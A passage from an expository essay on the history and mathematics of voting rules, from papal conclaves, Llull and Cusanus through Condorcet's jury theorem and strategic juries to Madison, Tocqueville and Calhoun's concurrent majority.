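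The first election under these rules, in 1276, took one day. Later popes suspended them, and long vacancies returned, including one of 27 months from 1292 to 1294. Celestine V, whose election ended that vacancy, brought the conclave back. The conclave rules kept the two-thirds threshold but made disagreement much more unpleasant for the cardinals.

In 1621 Gregory XV limited each conclave ballot to one name and barred cardinals from voting for themselves. Pius XII lifted that ban in 1945 but raised the threshold to two thirds plus one, so that a winner still needed two thirds without his own vote. John XXIII removed the extra vote in 1962, Paul VI restored it in 1975 and John Paul II removed it again in 1996. Ponsatí and Zápal, who trace these changes in *Electing the pope* (2026), also use a formal model to explain why two thirds might suit a conclave.

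John Paul II made a more important change at the same time. According to First Things' *The Voice of Two-Thirds is the Voice of God*, the cardinals could now elect a pope by simple majority after 33 unsuccessful ballots, or about eight days. The change was meant to break deadlocks, but it also gave cardinals less reason to compromise before then. At the 2005 conclave, 115 cardinals voted and a candidate needed 77 votes. A united group of 58 could have refused every compromise, waited for the threshold to fall and elected its own candidate, but the cardinals chose Benedict XVI on the second day.

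In 2007 Benedict restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot. If the cardinals are deadlocked for long, they must choose between the two leading candidates, who cannot vote, but the winner still needs two thirds. At the conclave of May 2025, 133 cardinals took part, so a candidate needed 89 votes and any 45 cardinals could block him. They elected Leo XIV on the fourth ballot, on the second day.

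### Llull's pairs and Cusanus's points

A threshold determines when a candidate has enough support, but it doesn't help electors compare several candidates. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a theologian from Majorca, proposed a method for comparing them. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim 2001) contains three of his texts on elections. In the earliest, probably from between 1274 and 1283, the electors compare every candidate with every other. The two under comparison leave the room, and the rest say on oath which of them is worthier. The winner gets a dot, or both do if they tie, and the candidate with the most dots wins. With *n* candidates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so sixteen candidates need 120.

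Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus (1401–64), probably copied out one of Llull's texts himself, but he proposed a different method for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. *The Church, the Councils, and Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008) includes his instructions of 1433–34. If there are ten candidates, each elector receives ten slips of paper, each with one candidate's name and the numbers 1 to 10. The elector secretly gives 1 to the least suitable candidate, 2 to the next and so on, up to 10 for the best. The candidate with the highest total wins.

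Suppose seven electors are choosing an abbess from three outside candidates. Four rank them in the order Agnes, Beatrice, Clare, and the other three in the order Beatrice, Clare, Agnes. Under Llull's method, the electors compare the candidates in pairs. Agnes beats both Beatrice and Clare by four to three, and Beatrice beats Clare by seven to none. Under Cusanus's method, each elector gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second and 1 to her last.

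| Candidate | Llull's dots | Cusanus's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 2 | (4 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 15 |
| Beatrice | 1 | (4 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 17 |
| Clare | 0 | (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 10 |

Llull's method elects Agnes, and Cusanus's elects Beatrice, even though four of the seven electors think Agnes is the best candidate. Beatrice wins on points because nobody ranks her last. The points roughly indicate how strongly electors prefer one candidate to another, but an elector who ranks Beatrice just below Agnes has to leave the same gap between them whether he thinks her almost as good or far worse.

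Cusanus's method is also easy to manipulate. If three of Agnes's four supporters dishonestly put Beatrice last, Beatrice falls to 14 points, Clare rises to 13 and Agnes wins with 15. A secret ballot makes such a plan harder to organise, since nobody can check that the others kept their promises, but it cannot stop an elector from misreporting her ranking.

Llull preferred open voting, at least in his text of 1299, because he thought electors who chose badly in public would be ashamed. He was thinking of monks and nuns who had to go on living together and were trying to discover God's will, whereas Cusanus was thinking of princes who made deals for their own advantage. McLean and colleagues use this contrast to explain why the two men's methods differ, since Llull was combining judgements and Cusanus was combining interests.

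The text of 1299 also describes a shortcut. Two candidates stand up, the loser sits down and the winner faces the next candidate, until everyone has had a turn. With nine candidates, this takes eight comparisons instead of 36. The shortcut always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, but in a majority cycle the result depends on the order in which candidates enter. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever enters last wins. With the full set of comparisons, each would have one dot, and Llull's rules for ties would call for another vote and then, if necessary, a lottery. McLean and colleagues think that Llull would not have adopted the shortcut if he had known about cycles. Borda and Condorcet revived the two methods in the eighteenth century.

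### Counting groups and exempting religion

At the Council of Constance (1414–17), which ended a schism between three rival popes, the members voted by nation so that the Italians, who had the most bishops, could not win by numbers alone. But counting groups can let a minority win. Christin quotes a treatise of 1683 about a committee of the Cistercian order of monks, with five members from each of five branches. A party with three of the five seats in three branches and none in the other two would win by three branches to two, with nine members against sixteen.

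The Reformation led some people to reject majority votes on religion. Protestant princes got their name in 1529, when they protested against a decision of the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, because they denied that a majority could bind them in matters of faith. Elsewhere, as Christin describes, townspeople voted on which faith to adopt, at Neuchâtel in 1530 and Ulm in 1531. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 gave the princes much of what they had wanted. On religious questions the Diet would divide into a Catholic and a Protestant body, and both had to agree to a decision, an early form of concurrent majority.

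### Pufendorf's three thresholds

In *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1632–94) compared unanimity, simple majority and qualified majority, or supermajority. He thought that founding a state required unanimity, because nobody had authority over people who had not yet agreed to join. Those who refused could stay outside. Once the state existed, its assemblies would normally decide by simple majority, since under unanimity one stubborn member could stop all business. The majority's authority came from the members' agreement to this procedure, so Pufendorf did not need to show that the larger side was usually right. To the objection that fools might outvote the wise, he replied that people would never agree on who was wise. The doctrine of the sounder part had faced the same difficulty.

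A body could also agree to require a qualified majority, as the cardinals had. Pufendorf treated the threshold as a matter of convention but held that every founding member had to consent.

Pufendorf also took up the question Pliny had raised, which the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had discussed in 1625. Grotius thought that judges could combine their votes only as far as their opinions overlapped. Suppose 45 judges want to acquit, 25 want a fine of ten coins and 30 want a fine of twenty. Anyone who wants a fine of twenty accepts a fine of at least ten, so the 55 can combine to impose ten. A death sentence does not include banishment, so Grotius would have kept those votes apart. By this reasoning Pliny was right to ask for separate counts. With Whitton's figures, however, the prisoners would then have gone free even though 55% of the senators wanted to punish them.

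## Condorcet's jury theorem and how far majorities can be trusted to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–94) tried to calculate how often majorities are right, a question Pufendorf had left open. He wanted to know how sure we must be that a verdict or law is correct to justify asking people to obey it when they took no part in making it. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, calls Condorcet's book one of the most cited and least read works on voting. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, Laplace gave the first formal proof of its best-known result, the jury theorem, in 1812, and scholars then forgot the theorem until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

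### The theorem

The theorem is about a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Condorcet's two conditions:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct answer, and *p* is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** Whichever answer is correct, learning that one voter got it right gives no clue as to whether another did.

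If both conditions hold, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, which rules out ties, the chance is

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *h* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* people out of *n*. With three voters at *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648.

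| Voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column shows the theorem in reverse. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to decide wrongly, and a single voter chosen at random would do better than the majority.

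Both columns follow from the law of large numbers. If each of 101 voters has a 0.6 chance of being right, about 40 will be wrong, and a wrong majority requires at least 51. When voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, many more of them are needed for a reliable majority. At *p* = 0.51, the majority of 1,001 voters is right 73.7% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98%.

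List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend the theorem to plurality votes among several options. Each voter needs only to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose there are three options, and each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct one and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the others. The correct option wins outright in 41% of elections with 11 voters and 96.5% of elections with 1,001, although most voters still choose a wrong option.

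The jury theorem assumes that there is a correct answer. A trial has one, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but Black doubted that elections had any independent standard of correctness. One response is to count a policy as correct if it benefits most people. Voters who can usually tell what is good for themselves will then tend to choose the correct policy by majority vote, though this standard ignores how much each person gains or loses.

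### Why the margin is the evidence

The theorem gives the chance that a vote will come out right before anyone has cast a ballot. Afterwards people know the count and want to know how far to believe it. Suppose *h* jurors vote guilty and *k* vote not guilty, and that guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of this count is C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᵏ. If the defendant is innocent, it is C(n, h) × (1 − p)ʰ × pᵏ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds of guilt:

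odds = (p/(1 − p))ʰ⁻ᵏ

Because the jurors are equally reliable, each vote for acquittal cancels one for conviction, so the formula depends on the surplus of votes and not on the size of the jury. At *p* = 0.6, each surplus vote multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury of 12 that convicts unanimously with a jury of 1,000 that convicts by 507 to 493. If each juror has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right, the first jury's margin of 12 gives odds of guilt of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. The second jury's margin of 14 gives odds of about 292 to 1. On these assumptions, the larger jury's 50.7% majority is stronger evidence of guilt than the smaller jury's unanimous verdict.

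List also points out that Condorcet's formula leaves out the prior probability of guilt. If that probability is one in a thousand, as it might be for someone picked at random, a margin of 12 votes raises it only to about 11%.

The comparison also takes *p* as known, which is a bigger problem for the large jury. If 1,000 jurors each had a 60% chance of being right, about 600 of them would agree, and a split as close as 507 to 493 would be extremely unlikely. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, therefore infer *p* from the result. When a large electorate divides 60 to 40, they conclude that voters are right either about 60% of the time or about 40% of the time, and the observer has to judge which is more believable. For the jury of 1,000, this method suggests a *p* of at most about 0.507. The odds of guilt are then (507/493)¹⁴, or about 1.5 to 1, so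 the probability that the majority is right falls from over 99% to 60%.

The percentage split therefore does matter when nobody knows how reliable the voters are. Someone who thinks well of their fellow citizens will find it hard to believe that they are right only 30% of the time, but could easily believe 49.9%. Goodin and Estlund say that such a person will find a vote of 70 to 30 more persuasive than one of 50.1 to 49.9.

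### Larger majorities in grave cases

The formula shows why Condorcet wanted larger majorities where a mistake would be grave. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A court should then convict only if the odds of guilt are at least 99 to 1. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote, and each juror is right with probability *p* = 0.6, a margin of 11 votes gives odds of 86 to 1 and a margin of 12 gives 130 to 1, so the court needs 12. If a wrongful conviction is 999 times as bad, it needs 18. With jurors at *p* = 0.9, a margin of 3 is enough in the first case and 4 in the second.

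| Jury size | Votes needed for a margin of 12 | Votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 (100%) | 8 |
| 100 | 56 (56%) | 67 |
| 1,000 | 506 (50.6%) | 667 |

A two-thirds rule is too lax for the small jury and far too strict for the large one. A vote of eight to four has a margin of 4, so the odds of guilt are only about 5 to 1. In the jury of 1,000, about 600 jurors will recognise a guilty defendant as guilty, so the vote will almost never reach 667. More generally, List proves that if *p* lies between one half and the required fraction, the chance of convicting a guilty defendant falls towards zero as the jury grows. Condorcet seems to have understood the importance of the margin, since in most of his later work he wrote of "a majority of 8" rather than a fraction, according to a passage that List quotes from McLean and Hewitt.

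List's result weakens the case for supermajority thresholds as protection against error. A fixed fraction may still have other merits, such as giving a minority a veto, and it can guard against error if jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence. Suppose they vote to convict 90% of guilty defendants but also 40% of innocent ones. A vote to convict then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a vote to acquit divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. One vote to acquit therefore offsets about 2.2 votes to convict, so with equal priors the evidence favours guilt only when more than about 69% of the jury votes to convict, which is close to a two-thirds rule.

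### Correlated errors and shared misinformation

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. If a witness lies convincingly, the whole jury hears the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes, including a shared language, shared methods and noise or heat in the room. When one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so others are more likely to be wrong too.

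Theorists can restore independence by considering each set of circumstances separately. Once we know that a jury heard a lying witness, learning that one juror is mistaken may not help us predict whether another is. But most jurors in such cases will probably be wrong, so the competence condition fails. It is hard to find a realistic case in which both of Condorcet's conditions hold.

Suppose the shared evidence is helpful in 75% of cases and misleading in the other 25%. If each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is helpful and 0.3 when it is misleading, the average voter is still right 60% of the time.

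| Voters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 75.0% |

When voters share the same evidence, the majority of a large group is right if that evidence is helpful and wrong if it is misleading. If the evidence is helpful 75% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and adding another million voters would not change that. The group would need better or more varied evidence to be right more often.

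Dietrich and Spiekermann answer the objection with a weaker theorem. They assume only that voters' accuracy is above 0.5 by any given amount at least as often as it is below 0.5 by the same amount, so that 0.7, for example, is at least as common as 0.3. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, which is the part of Condorcet's result that matters for choosing between a large body and a small one. His most striking conclusion, that a group's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, now holds only if the circumstances always favour the truth. Otherwise accuracy levels off below 100%.

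Shared misinformation can make an overwhelming majority weak evidence that it is right. In August 1964 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 (98%) for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators could be right either 98% or only 2% of the time on such a question. They conclude that the senators were all relying on one source, President Johnson's fabrications. If so, the 88 votes were about as much evidence as one person's word. Goodin and Estlund would also be suspicious of a 90–10 vote on a racially charged question in an electorate that was 90% white and 10% black, because the voters may have been following group loyalty instead of judging the question.

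Discussion before the vote gives people more evidence in common, which might seem to make matters worse, but it also lets each of them draw on more sources. If one juror knows that the witness has lied before, telling the others could turn a misleading case into an easy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deliberation can be expected to improve judgement in most cases, but that groups can also spread bad evidence or follow a bad leader.

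Condorcet knew that voters might influence one another, vote in bad faith or differ in ability. He discussed all three problems in his introduction, but Urken points out that a well-known student translation leaves out the 28 pages that cover them.

### Unequal competence

In the *Laches*, Socrates asked whether one trained person's opinion should outweigh the votes of four others. Suppose the trained person is right 90% of the time and each of the others 60%. A simple majority of the five would be right 78.6% of the time, so the group would do better to let the trained person decide alone.

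The margin formula can be adapted to find the best rule. When voters differ, a vote from someone with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds by that person's own p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group should give each voter a weight of

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and choose the side with the greater total weight, assuming independent errors and equal priors. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is log 9 = 2.20 and each of the others has log 1.5 = 0.41. Four of them together have 1.62, so they can't outvote the expert, but six have 2.43 and can if they all agree. A voter at 0.5 has no weight. A voter at 0.4 has a negative weight, because anyone who is usually wrong provides evidence for the opposite answer. If everyone has the same *p* above one half, the weights are equal and the rule becomes simple majority.

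A group's size can make up for its members' lack of skill. Deciding by simple majority, about 40 independent voters who each have a 0.6 probability of being right are as reliable as one expert with a 0.9 probability. But if each new voter is less likely to be right than the last, a larger group can be less reliable, and the theorem no longer supports letting everyone vote.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of *p*. A weather service can check its forecasters against the weather, but political decisions rarely come with such a record, and a voter who is good at judging defence policy may be poor at judging schools. If the supposed expert is actually right only 60% of the time, letting that person decide is a mistake, because a simple majority of all five would be right 68.3% of the time.

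Voters may also do some of the weighting themselves. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models a vote in which people with poor information abstain and leave the decision to those who know more. The resulting turnout is optimal, and in simple examples it is 50–60%. In the group of five, if the four less reliable voters stayed at home, accuracy would rise from 78.6% to 90%. This only works if people have a fair idea of how much they know, because a confident voter with bad information will still vote.

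### Strategic jurors and unanimity

The calculations so far assume that people vote for the answer they believe is right. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that jurors who want only a correct verdict may have reason to vote against their own judgement, and that a unanimity rule can then convict more innocent people than a majority rule.

Suppose six jurors each receive a private indication of guilt or innocence that is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If every juror followed their own indication, the jury would unanimously convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%.

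Under unanimity, a juror whose indication points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other five all vote guilty. If they are voting honestly, there are then five indications of guilt against her one of innocence. With that margin of 4, the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so she should vote guilty. But if every juror reasoned this way, they would all vote guilty whatever they had seen, and no one could learn anything from a guilty vote.

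In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy, jurors whose private evidence points to innocence vote guilty 65% of the time. The other five jurors' guilty votes then provide just enough evidence to cancel one juror's private evidence of innocence. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.65), or about 0.76, and all six do so about 19% of the time. If four votes were enough to convict, honest voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 7% of innocent defendants instead of 19% and acquit 26% of guilty ones instead of 48%.

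As the number of jurors grows, the chance of error goes to zero under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, but under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent defendant in this example approaches 23%.

Real jurors may not reason like this, and many would rather vote honestly than work out when their vote will matter. They also talk before they vote. If the six jurors shared their indications, they would all know whether the evidence was split five to one or three to three, and nobody would need to infer it from how the others might vote.

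Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Subjects in groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars they had been given, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. One jar stood for guilt and the other for innocence. Each subject privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's main color 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, and some took a straw vote first. The theory makes the following predictions for groups without a straw vote, counting four votes as a majority of six.

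| Group and rule | Vote guilty despite an indication of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 3, majority | 0% | 22% |
| 3, unanimity | 31% | 14% |
| 6, majority | 0% | 7% |
| 6, unanimity | 65% | 19% |

So even in theory, unanimity is worse for innocent defendants only in the larger group. In the experiment, many subjects under unanimity voted to convict against their own information, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

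The two findings are compatible. If every juror with an indication of guilt votes guilty, a unanimous jury of six convicts more innocent people than a majority-rule jury only when at least 49% of those with indications of innocence also vote guilty. Mistakes matter too, because under unanimity a single mistaken vote for acquittal prevents a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people respond to incentives but sometimes make errors. The experiment supports the claim that voting rules change how people vote, but it counts against abandoning unanimity to protect the innocent.

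### Should the knowledgeable rule?

Epistocracy is a modern version of Plato's proposal to give power to those who know. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant could fairly object to a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or did not understand it, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant or irrational voters choose the people who govern them. He considers several alternatives, including extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, an idea related to Mill's plural voting. In the jury theorem's terms, he fears that *p*, a voter's chance of being right, is below one half on some important questions, in which case a large electorate would almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

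Hélène Landemore defends democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013) by arguing that a diverse group that deliberates and then votes by majority can judge better than a few able people. Her argument is close to Aristotle's but adds modern work on diversity and the jury theorem. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann rely more heavily on the theorem in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). Under the theorem, a panel of 11 experts who are each right 80% of the time reaches the correct answer in 98.8% of cases, while 1,001 citizens who are each right 55% of the time do so in 99.9%.

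Those figures assume independent errors for both groups. When members share evidence, a large group's accuracy depends mainly on how often most of them are misled at the same time. If that happens to the public in 25% of cases and to a large body of experts in 10%, the experts will do better. But if the experts' similar careers and backgrounds mislead most of them in 30% of cases, the public will do better, even if the average expert knows more. Voters' poor scores on factual quizzes support Brennan's claim that they are ignorant, but do not show which group is misled together more often. Evidence that voters' mistakes lean in one direction would be a stronger objection to democracy.

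Theorists also disagree about who may judge competence. David Estlund accepts that some citizens know more than others, but he rejects epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, because nobody can identify the more knowledgeable ones beyond reasonable doubt, so the people it excluded could reasonably object. The worry about experts' shared backgrounds is a version of the demographic objection, which Brennan has tried to answer. Under one scheme he has defended, everyone would still vote, but voters would also take a short quiz and state their age, sex, income and other demographic details. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks.

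This would stop a well-informed but unrepresentative group from deciding for everyone else. But someone would still have to choose the quiz questions and the statistical model, and in a close election either choice could determine the winner. The scheme also assumes that people who know the facts on the quiz are more likely to be right about the question on the ballot. Researchers can check that assumption when the answer eventually becomes known, as with an economic forecast. It is much harder to check for a choice between two parties, because nobody finds out how the losing party would have governed.

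## The tyranny of the majority, from Madison to Mill

Condorcet studied majorities that make mistakes. Two years after his book appeared, the American politician James Madison (1751–1836) was more worried about majorities that deliberately take what they want from other people. For example, debtors who outnumber creditors may judge their own interests correctly when they vote to cancel all debts, but the creditors lose their money.

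In 1787 the thirteen American states belonged to a loose confederation with a weak Congress. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote the *Federalist* essays to persuade New Yorkers to accept a new constitution with a stronger national government.

### Madison's large republic

Madison (1787), in *The Federalist 10*, defines a faction as a majority or minority of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the community's lasting interests. He thought factions would exist wherever people were free, and that their most common and durable source was the unequal distribution of property. Legislators who vote on a bill about debts are often creditors or debtors, so they judge their own case, and the larger side usually wins. When a majority sets taxes, its members save every shilling they shift onto the minority.

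Voting can defeat a faction only if the faction is a minority. Madison did not expect morality or religion to restrain a majority faction, so the remaining options were to prevent a majority from sharing the same unjust aim or to make it hard for people who shared one to act together. A small direct democracy could do neither, because its citizens met in person and soon found out that they agreed.

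Madison thought elected representatives might be wiser and fairer than the voters, but he admitted that dishonest men could win elections and then betray the people. He relied more on the size of the country. If debtors are 60% of the voters in one state and 40% in each of nine others of equal size, they can cancel debts in the first state, but in a union of all ten, debtors are only 42% of the voters and need allies. Even a national majority that wanted to cancel debts would find it harder to organise because its members would be scattered.

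The argument depends on unjust majorities being local. If debtors are instead 40% of one state and 60% of the other nine, joining the union exposes the first state's creditors to a hostile majority of 58%. National parties and faster communication have also made it much easier to organise over long distances.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison added a second kind of protection, against the government itself. The constitution would divide power between the states and the nation, and then among separate branches whose officials had the means and the personal motive to resist one another. Because the legislature was the strongest branch, it would have two houses, elected in different ways. Madison also considered protecting minorities through an authority independent of the people, such as a hereditary king, but thought this unreliable because a king might side with the majority or turn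 against everyone.

### The Federalist case against supermajorities

Madison and Hamilton opposed higher thresholds as a general remedy. Under the confederation each state had one vote in Congress, and the most important measures needed nine of the thirteen votes. Hamilton (1787), in *The Federalist 22*, called this apparent remedy "a poison". When several states failed to attend, Delaware or Rhode Island, each with about a sixtieth of the population, could stop all business. The threshold also did not guarantee popular support, since Hamilton could list nine states that together had less than half of the people.

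Hamilton's main point was that governments often have to act. If a rule designed to restrain the majority lets a stubborn minority block any decision, the majority must either accept the minority's terms or leave an urgent problem unaddressed.

Hamilton also thought that high thresholds made bribery cheaper. Suppose the country wants to make peace, but an ally will pay for votes to keep the war going. In an assembly of 99 members, the ally needs to buy 50 votes to defeat a peace treaty under simple majority, but only 34 under a two-thirds rule. A higher threshold makes bribery cheaper only when the aim is to prevent action. A foreign power that wanted a harmful treaty approved would need 66 votes instead of 50. The constitution Hamilton was defending required two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty.

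Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 58*, conceded that requiring more than a majority might shield some interests and slow hasty laws, but he thought the disadvantages were greater. Whenever justice required a new law, power would pass to the minority. If the requirement covered only certain subjects, a self-interested minority could use it to escape fair sacrifices or to demand favours in an emergency. Raising the quorum (the number of members who must be present for a valid vote) would also encourage members to walk out. In a body of 100, 50 absentees can stop business if the quorum is 51, but only 34 are needed if it is 67.

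### Tocqueville on law and opinion

Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–59), a French magistrate, toured the United States in 1831–32. According to Touro's *Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France*, he popularised the phrase "tyranny of the majority", which may go back to John Adams. His chapter *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences*, in *Democracy in America* (1835), concerns the state governments, which he thought the majority controlled completely.

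Tocqueville asked where someone wronged by the majority could go for help. Public opinion was the majority's opinion, the legislature obeyed the majority, and the militia and juries were made up of its members. In some states the majority even elected the judges. Madison had wanted the two houses of a legislature to differ, but in the states the members of both houses came from the same classes and were elected in the same way, so the two houses behaved much like a single assembly.

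Tocqueville argued that America had no reliable safeguard against a tyrannical majority, though he did not claim that its majorities often behaved tyrannically. If one man with unlimited power might abuse it, he argued, so might a majority, because people do not change their characters by joining together. One difference is that majorities change, and Tocqueville observed that American parties accepted defeat because each hoped to win later. He thought a group such as an aristocracy would have no such hope, because it could win over the majority only by giving up the privileges in dispute.

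In a footnote, Tocqueville describes two cases in which the majority imposed its will without needing to pass a law. In Baltimore during the War of 1812, a mob attacked a newspaper that opposed the war. The militia ignored a call to help, and the authorities put the editors in prison for their own safety. The mob broke in and killed one of them, and a jury acquitted the attackers. In Pennsylvania, he asked why he had seen no Black voters at the polls, although free Black men had the legal right to vote. A resident told him that they stayed away for fear of violence, and that magistrates could not protect them against the prejudices of the majority.

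Tocqueville thought the pressure of opinion could be harder to resist than a king's police. Once the majority had decided, a dissenter kept his property and his civil rights, but nobody would vote for him, his neighbours avoided him, and people who privately agreed with him kept quiet. The Inquisition had failed to keep anti-religious books out of Spain, whereas in America, he claimed, nobody even wanted to publish them. He exaggerated. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison began publishing *The Liberator* in Boston in 1831, though a mob dragged him through the streets four years later.

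Tocqueville's *Causes Which Mitigate the Tyranny of the Majority in the United States* identifies several existing restraints on the majority. State governments relied on town and county officials whom they did not fully control, so an oppressive law might not be enforced everywhere. Lawyers disliked sudden change, and judges could refuse to apply unconstitutional laws, though Tocqueville feared that electing judges would destroy their independence. Local control is a less certain protection than he suggests, since in Pennsylvania the local majority kept Black voters away from the polls.

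### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun (1782–1850), a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, thought none of these restraints would hold. His *Disquisition on Government*, which appeared after his death and is included in Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*, argues as follows:

1. People feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others, so anyone with power tends to use it for their own benefit.
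2. Elections make officials answer to the voters, but this only transfers power to the majority, which has the same tendency.
3. Government always gives a majority something to take. Even if everyone pays equal taxes, the money goes to some people more than others.
4. Different interests will bargain with one another until they form a majority, and a large, varied country makes it easier for them to exploit the rest.
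5. A written constitution cannot stop them, because the majority will interpret it. Separating the branches of government does not help either if the same majority controls them all.
6. Each major interest therefore needs the power to block measures that affect it.

To illustrate the third step, suppose 100 people each pay $10 in tax, and the government spends the $1,000 on salaries and contracts for 51 of them. Each of the 51 receives about $19.60, a net gain of about $9.60, while the other 49 lose $10 each. The example overstates the conflict because it leaves out the work the 51 do in return and the value of any services that everyone uses.

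Calhoun called an ordinary majority of all voters the numerical majority. He wanted any government action that affected interests unequally to require a concurrent majority, meaning the consent of every interest. The Peace of Westphalia had required a concurrent majority only on religious questions. If 1,000 voters belonged to three recognised groups, a proposal to raise the tax on exported cotton would need the consent of all three groups if it affected them unequally, even if most of the 1,000 voters supported it.

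| Group | For | Against | Group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 farmers | 320 | 80 | Yes |
| 300 merchants | 240 | 60 | Yes |
| 300 planters | 140 | 160 | No |
| All 1,000 voters | 700 | 300 | Fails |

The proposal has 70% support, enough to pass by simple majority or by two thirds, but it fails because most of the planters oppose it. The planters are 30% of the voters, and the 160 who oppose the proposal, 16% of all voters, are enough to decide the question for their group. A proposal whose opponents were spread evenly, with 51% support in every group, would pass with 490 of the 1,000 voters against it.

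The obvious objection to giving each group a veto is that government would come to a halt. Calhoun replied that the danger of anarchy would force the groups to compromise, just as twelve jurors who must agree usually reach a verdict. He also cited Poland, which survived for more than two centuries while any member of its parliament, the Diet, could veto a law. He blamed its fall on neighbours who interfered in the election of its kings. Hamilton had used the Diet as a warning, and foreign interference was one of the dangers he expected from a veto.

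Another weakness of the comparison with a jury is that jurors who fail to agree have not finished their work, whereas a group that likes the existing law gets what it wants by refusing to agree. The pressure to compromise therefore falls mainly on the people who want change.

### Whom the veto protected

Calhoun, who called slavery "a positive good" in the Senate in 1837, built his theory to protect it. During a dispute over import taxes, he had first defended a state's power to block federal law, but the free states were growing faster than the slave states, and he feared a national majority hostile to slavery. Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* describes the theory as a way to control majority rule, especially in sectional disputes over slavery. Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* explains that the minority he wanted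 to protect was the South. The Confederate constitution later adopted his ideas.

Calhoun's argument counted only white citizens as the South. Enslaved people made up about 58% of South Carolina's population in 1850, but they could not vote. Calhoun assumed that members of a group had the same interest in relation to the government, so the group's majority could safely speak for them all. He also described liberty as a reward that people had to earn, and denied that all men are born free and equal. His veto would have given slaveholders more protection against the rest of the country, but the people they enslaved could not have used it and would have had no protection.

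People who reject Calhoun's purpose can still find a group veto useful, and power-sharing systems such as Northern Ireland's include one. If enslaved people had been one of the recognised groups, they could have blocked the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which made it easier for owners to recapture people who had escaped. But they could not have abolished slavery, because the slaveholders would have had a veto too.

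A blocking power can therefore protect a vulnerable group against a new law if the group itself holds that power. It cannot free people from existing oppression, and it makes their position worse if their oppressors hold the veto. Madison's objection in *The Federalist 58*, that a minority could obstruct new laws required by justice, fits this case. Someone must also decide which groups get a veto. In his introduction to Calhoun's works, Ross Lence asks how a system of state vetoes would protect a minority within a state from that state's own majority.

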